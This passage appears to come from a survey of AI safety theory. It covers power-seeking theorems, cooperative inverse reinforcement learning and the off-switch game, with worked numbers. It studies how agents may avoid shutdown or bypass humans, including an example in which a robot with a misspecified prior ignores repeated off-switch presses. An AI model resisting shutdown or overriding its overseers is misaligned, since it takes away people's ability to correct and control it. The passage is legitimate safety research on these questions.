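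Another problem with applying the original theorem directly to hyperstates is that it would reassign rewards among them, and so count goals such as "be in room 2 while 70% confident that door 1 is the exit". Few designers would give an agent such a goal, and the number of these goals depends on how finely one divides beliefs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection about physical states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that more goals favour entering it than staying active. Either agents would go there, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide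 to its behaviour.

The objection is strong against treating the count as a forecast, and even stronger for hyperstates. It is weaker against comparisons like Tarsney's, where one option includes everything another offers, because these comparisons don't depend on the number of states.

Thorstad also objects that reassigned rewards do not influence what an agent does. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut down, even if most reassignments of those values favour staying on. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an agent's uncertainty about its own reward is already part of its expected-value calculation. An uncertain agent averages over the possible reward functions, and the action that is best on average can differ from the one that is best under most of them. Suppose the agent considers four reward functions equally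 likely. Staying on is better by 0.1 under three of them, and shutdown is better by 1 under the fourth. On average, shutdown is better by 0.175.

The theorem is about our uncertainty over what goals an agent will have. It supports a prediction only if it is reasonable to weight the reassignments roughly equally, and Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Evidence about training is relevant here. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations, but whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question.

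### Uncertainty about what people want

If an agent can't learn more about its reward function, it acts on the average of the possible reward functions. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives it a way to learn. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that this makes the human's behaviour evidence about what they value.

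Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this problem with two decision-makers to a POMDP by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible reward function. The human, who knows the true reward function, takes the action the rule specifies for it. The reward function is then a hidden state that never changes, the human's action is an observation that depends on it, and the coordinator solves a known problem. The optimal pair of policies depends only on the physical state and the robot's belief about the reward function. But with only 4 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, the coordinator has 4¹⁰, or about a million, rules to consider at each step.

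The reduction yields the best joint plan under a shared prior. That plan works with a real person only if the person behaves as the plan assumes and the prior includes what the person actually wants.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a smaller version, the *off-switch game*, to study when a robot will let a person turn it off. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. If the plan is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, acting at once has an expected value of 0.4. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly has an expected value of 0.6 · 4, or 2.4, so the robot waits.

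If the robot knew the plan's value, it would never strictly prefer to wait, since it could get the same result by itself. It has a reason to defer only under the mixture, so checking each candidate separately would not reveal that reason.

The robot's incentive to defer depends on how reliable the human seems. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the game with two probabilities, one for what the human prefers and one for whether the human acts rationally. In the example, if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4 − 4.4e, and the robot defers if e is below 0.45. If the robot's confidence in the plan rises from 0.6 to 0.95, it defers only if e is below about 0.06. If the robot is certain the plan is good, it won't defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

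Whether the robot should defer to the human also depends on what each of them knows. In 2024, Garber and colleagues studied a version where both have private information. They found that even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goals, the best joint policy sometimes has the robot bypass the human. The original result assumed that the human could judge the plan at least as well as the robot, which this version does not assume.

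### When the prior leaves out the human's real preferences

Ryan Carey raised the main objection in 2018, constructing scenarios in which a robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made a mistake in the set of reward functions it considers. The robot obeys because it treats the command as information about value, and after such a mistake the command may not carry that information for the robot.

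Whether the robot's prior gives the truth any probability matters more than the size of the error. Suppose a plan is harmful, but the robot assigns probability 0.999 to the plan being worth 4 and 0.001 to it being worth −5. It also thinks the human presses the wrong button 2% of the time. After one press of the off switch, its confidence that the plan is good falls to 0.95. The plan still has an expected value of about 3.6, so a robot that can ignore the switch carries on. A second press, which the robot treats as independent of the first, lowers its confidence to 0.29, and it stops. A robot with a prior of 1 treats every press as another mistake and never stops. This could happen if, for example, the plan is harmful because it makes noise at night, and none of the reward functions the robot considers includes noise.

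In related work from 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people are imperfect at giving orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. But it does worse if its model omits something people care about or is wrong about how rational they are. They proposed that a robot obey at first and check how often its model would have led it to disobey. Frequent disagreement at the start suggests a problem with the model, since a good model should give the robot little reason to disobey before it has seen many orders. In the example, a robot that is certain of its plan assigns three presses in a row a probability of 8 in a million. Its updating doesn't take this low probability into account because the robot has no alternative explanation, but a separate check could detect it.

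Another reply is to improve how the robot learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier Bayesian version of the off-switch game because the robot doesn't learn the human's preferences. In the new version, the robot infers the human's utilities from the human's choices before deciding whether to defer. This gives the robot more evidence about the preferences it considers possible, but it doesn't help with a preference that none of the robot's hypotheses can express.

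Carey's own suggestion is to look for designs whose obedience depends on less, such as one small, verified module instead of an entire prior and reward model. Carey and Everitt took up a similar aim in 2023 with three conditions, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates:

- *obedience*: if the human says "off", the system really does shut down;
- *vigilance*: the human says "off" whenever the available information makes shutdown look better than continuing;
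- *caution*: shutting down immediately has an expected value of at least 0.

None of these requires the robot to have the right hypotheses about human preferences. They depend instead on the shutdown mechanism and on the human noticing when something is wrong. *Core Safety Values* also proves that such obedience and benefit to people are logically independent, so a robot that always allows shutdown may still be useless or harmful while it runs. Making deference a fixed requirement protects it from errors in the robot's prior, but also prevents a well-informed robot from overruling a mistaken human when it would be right to do so. That seems a reasonable trade-off if there is a real chance that the prior leaves out something people care about.
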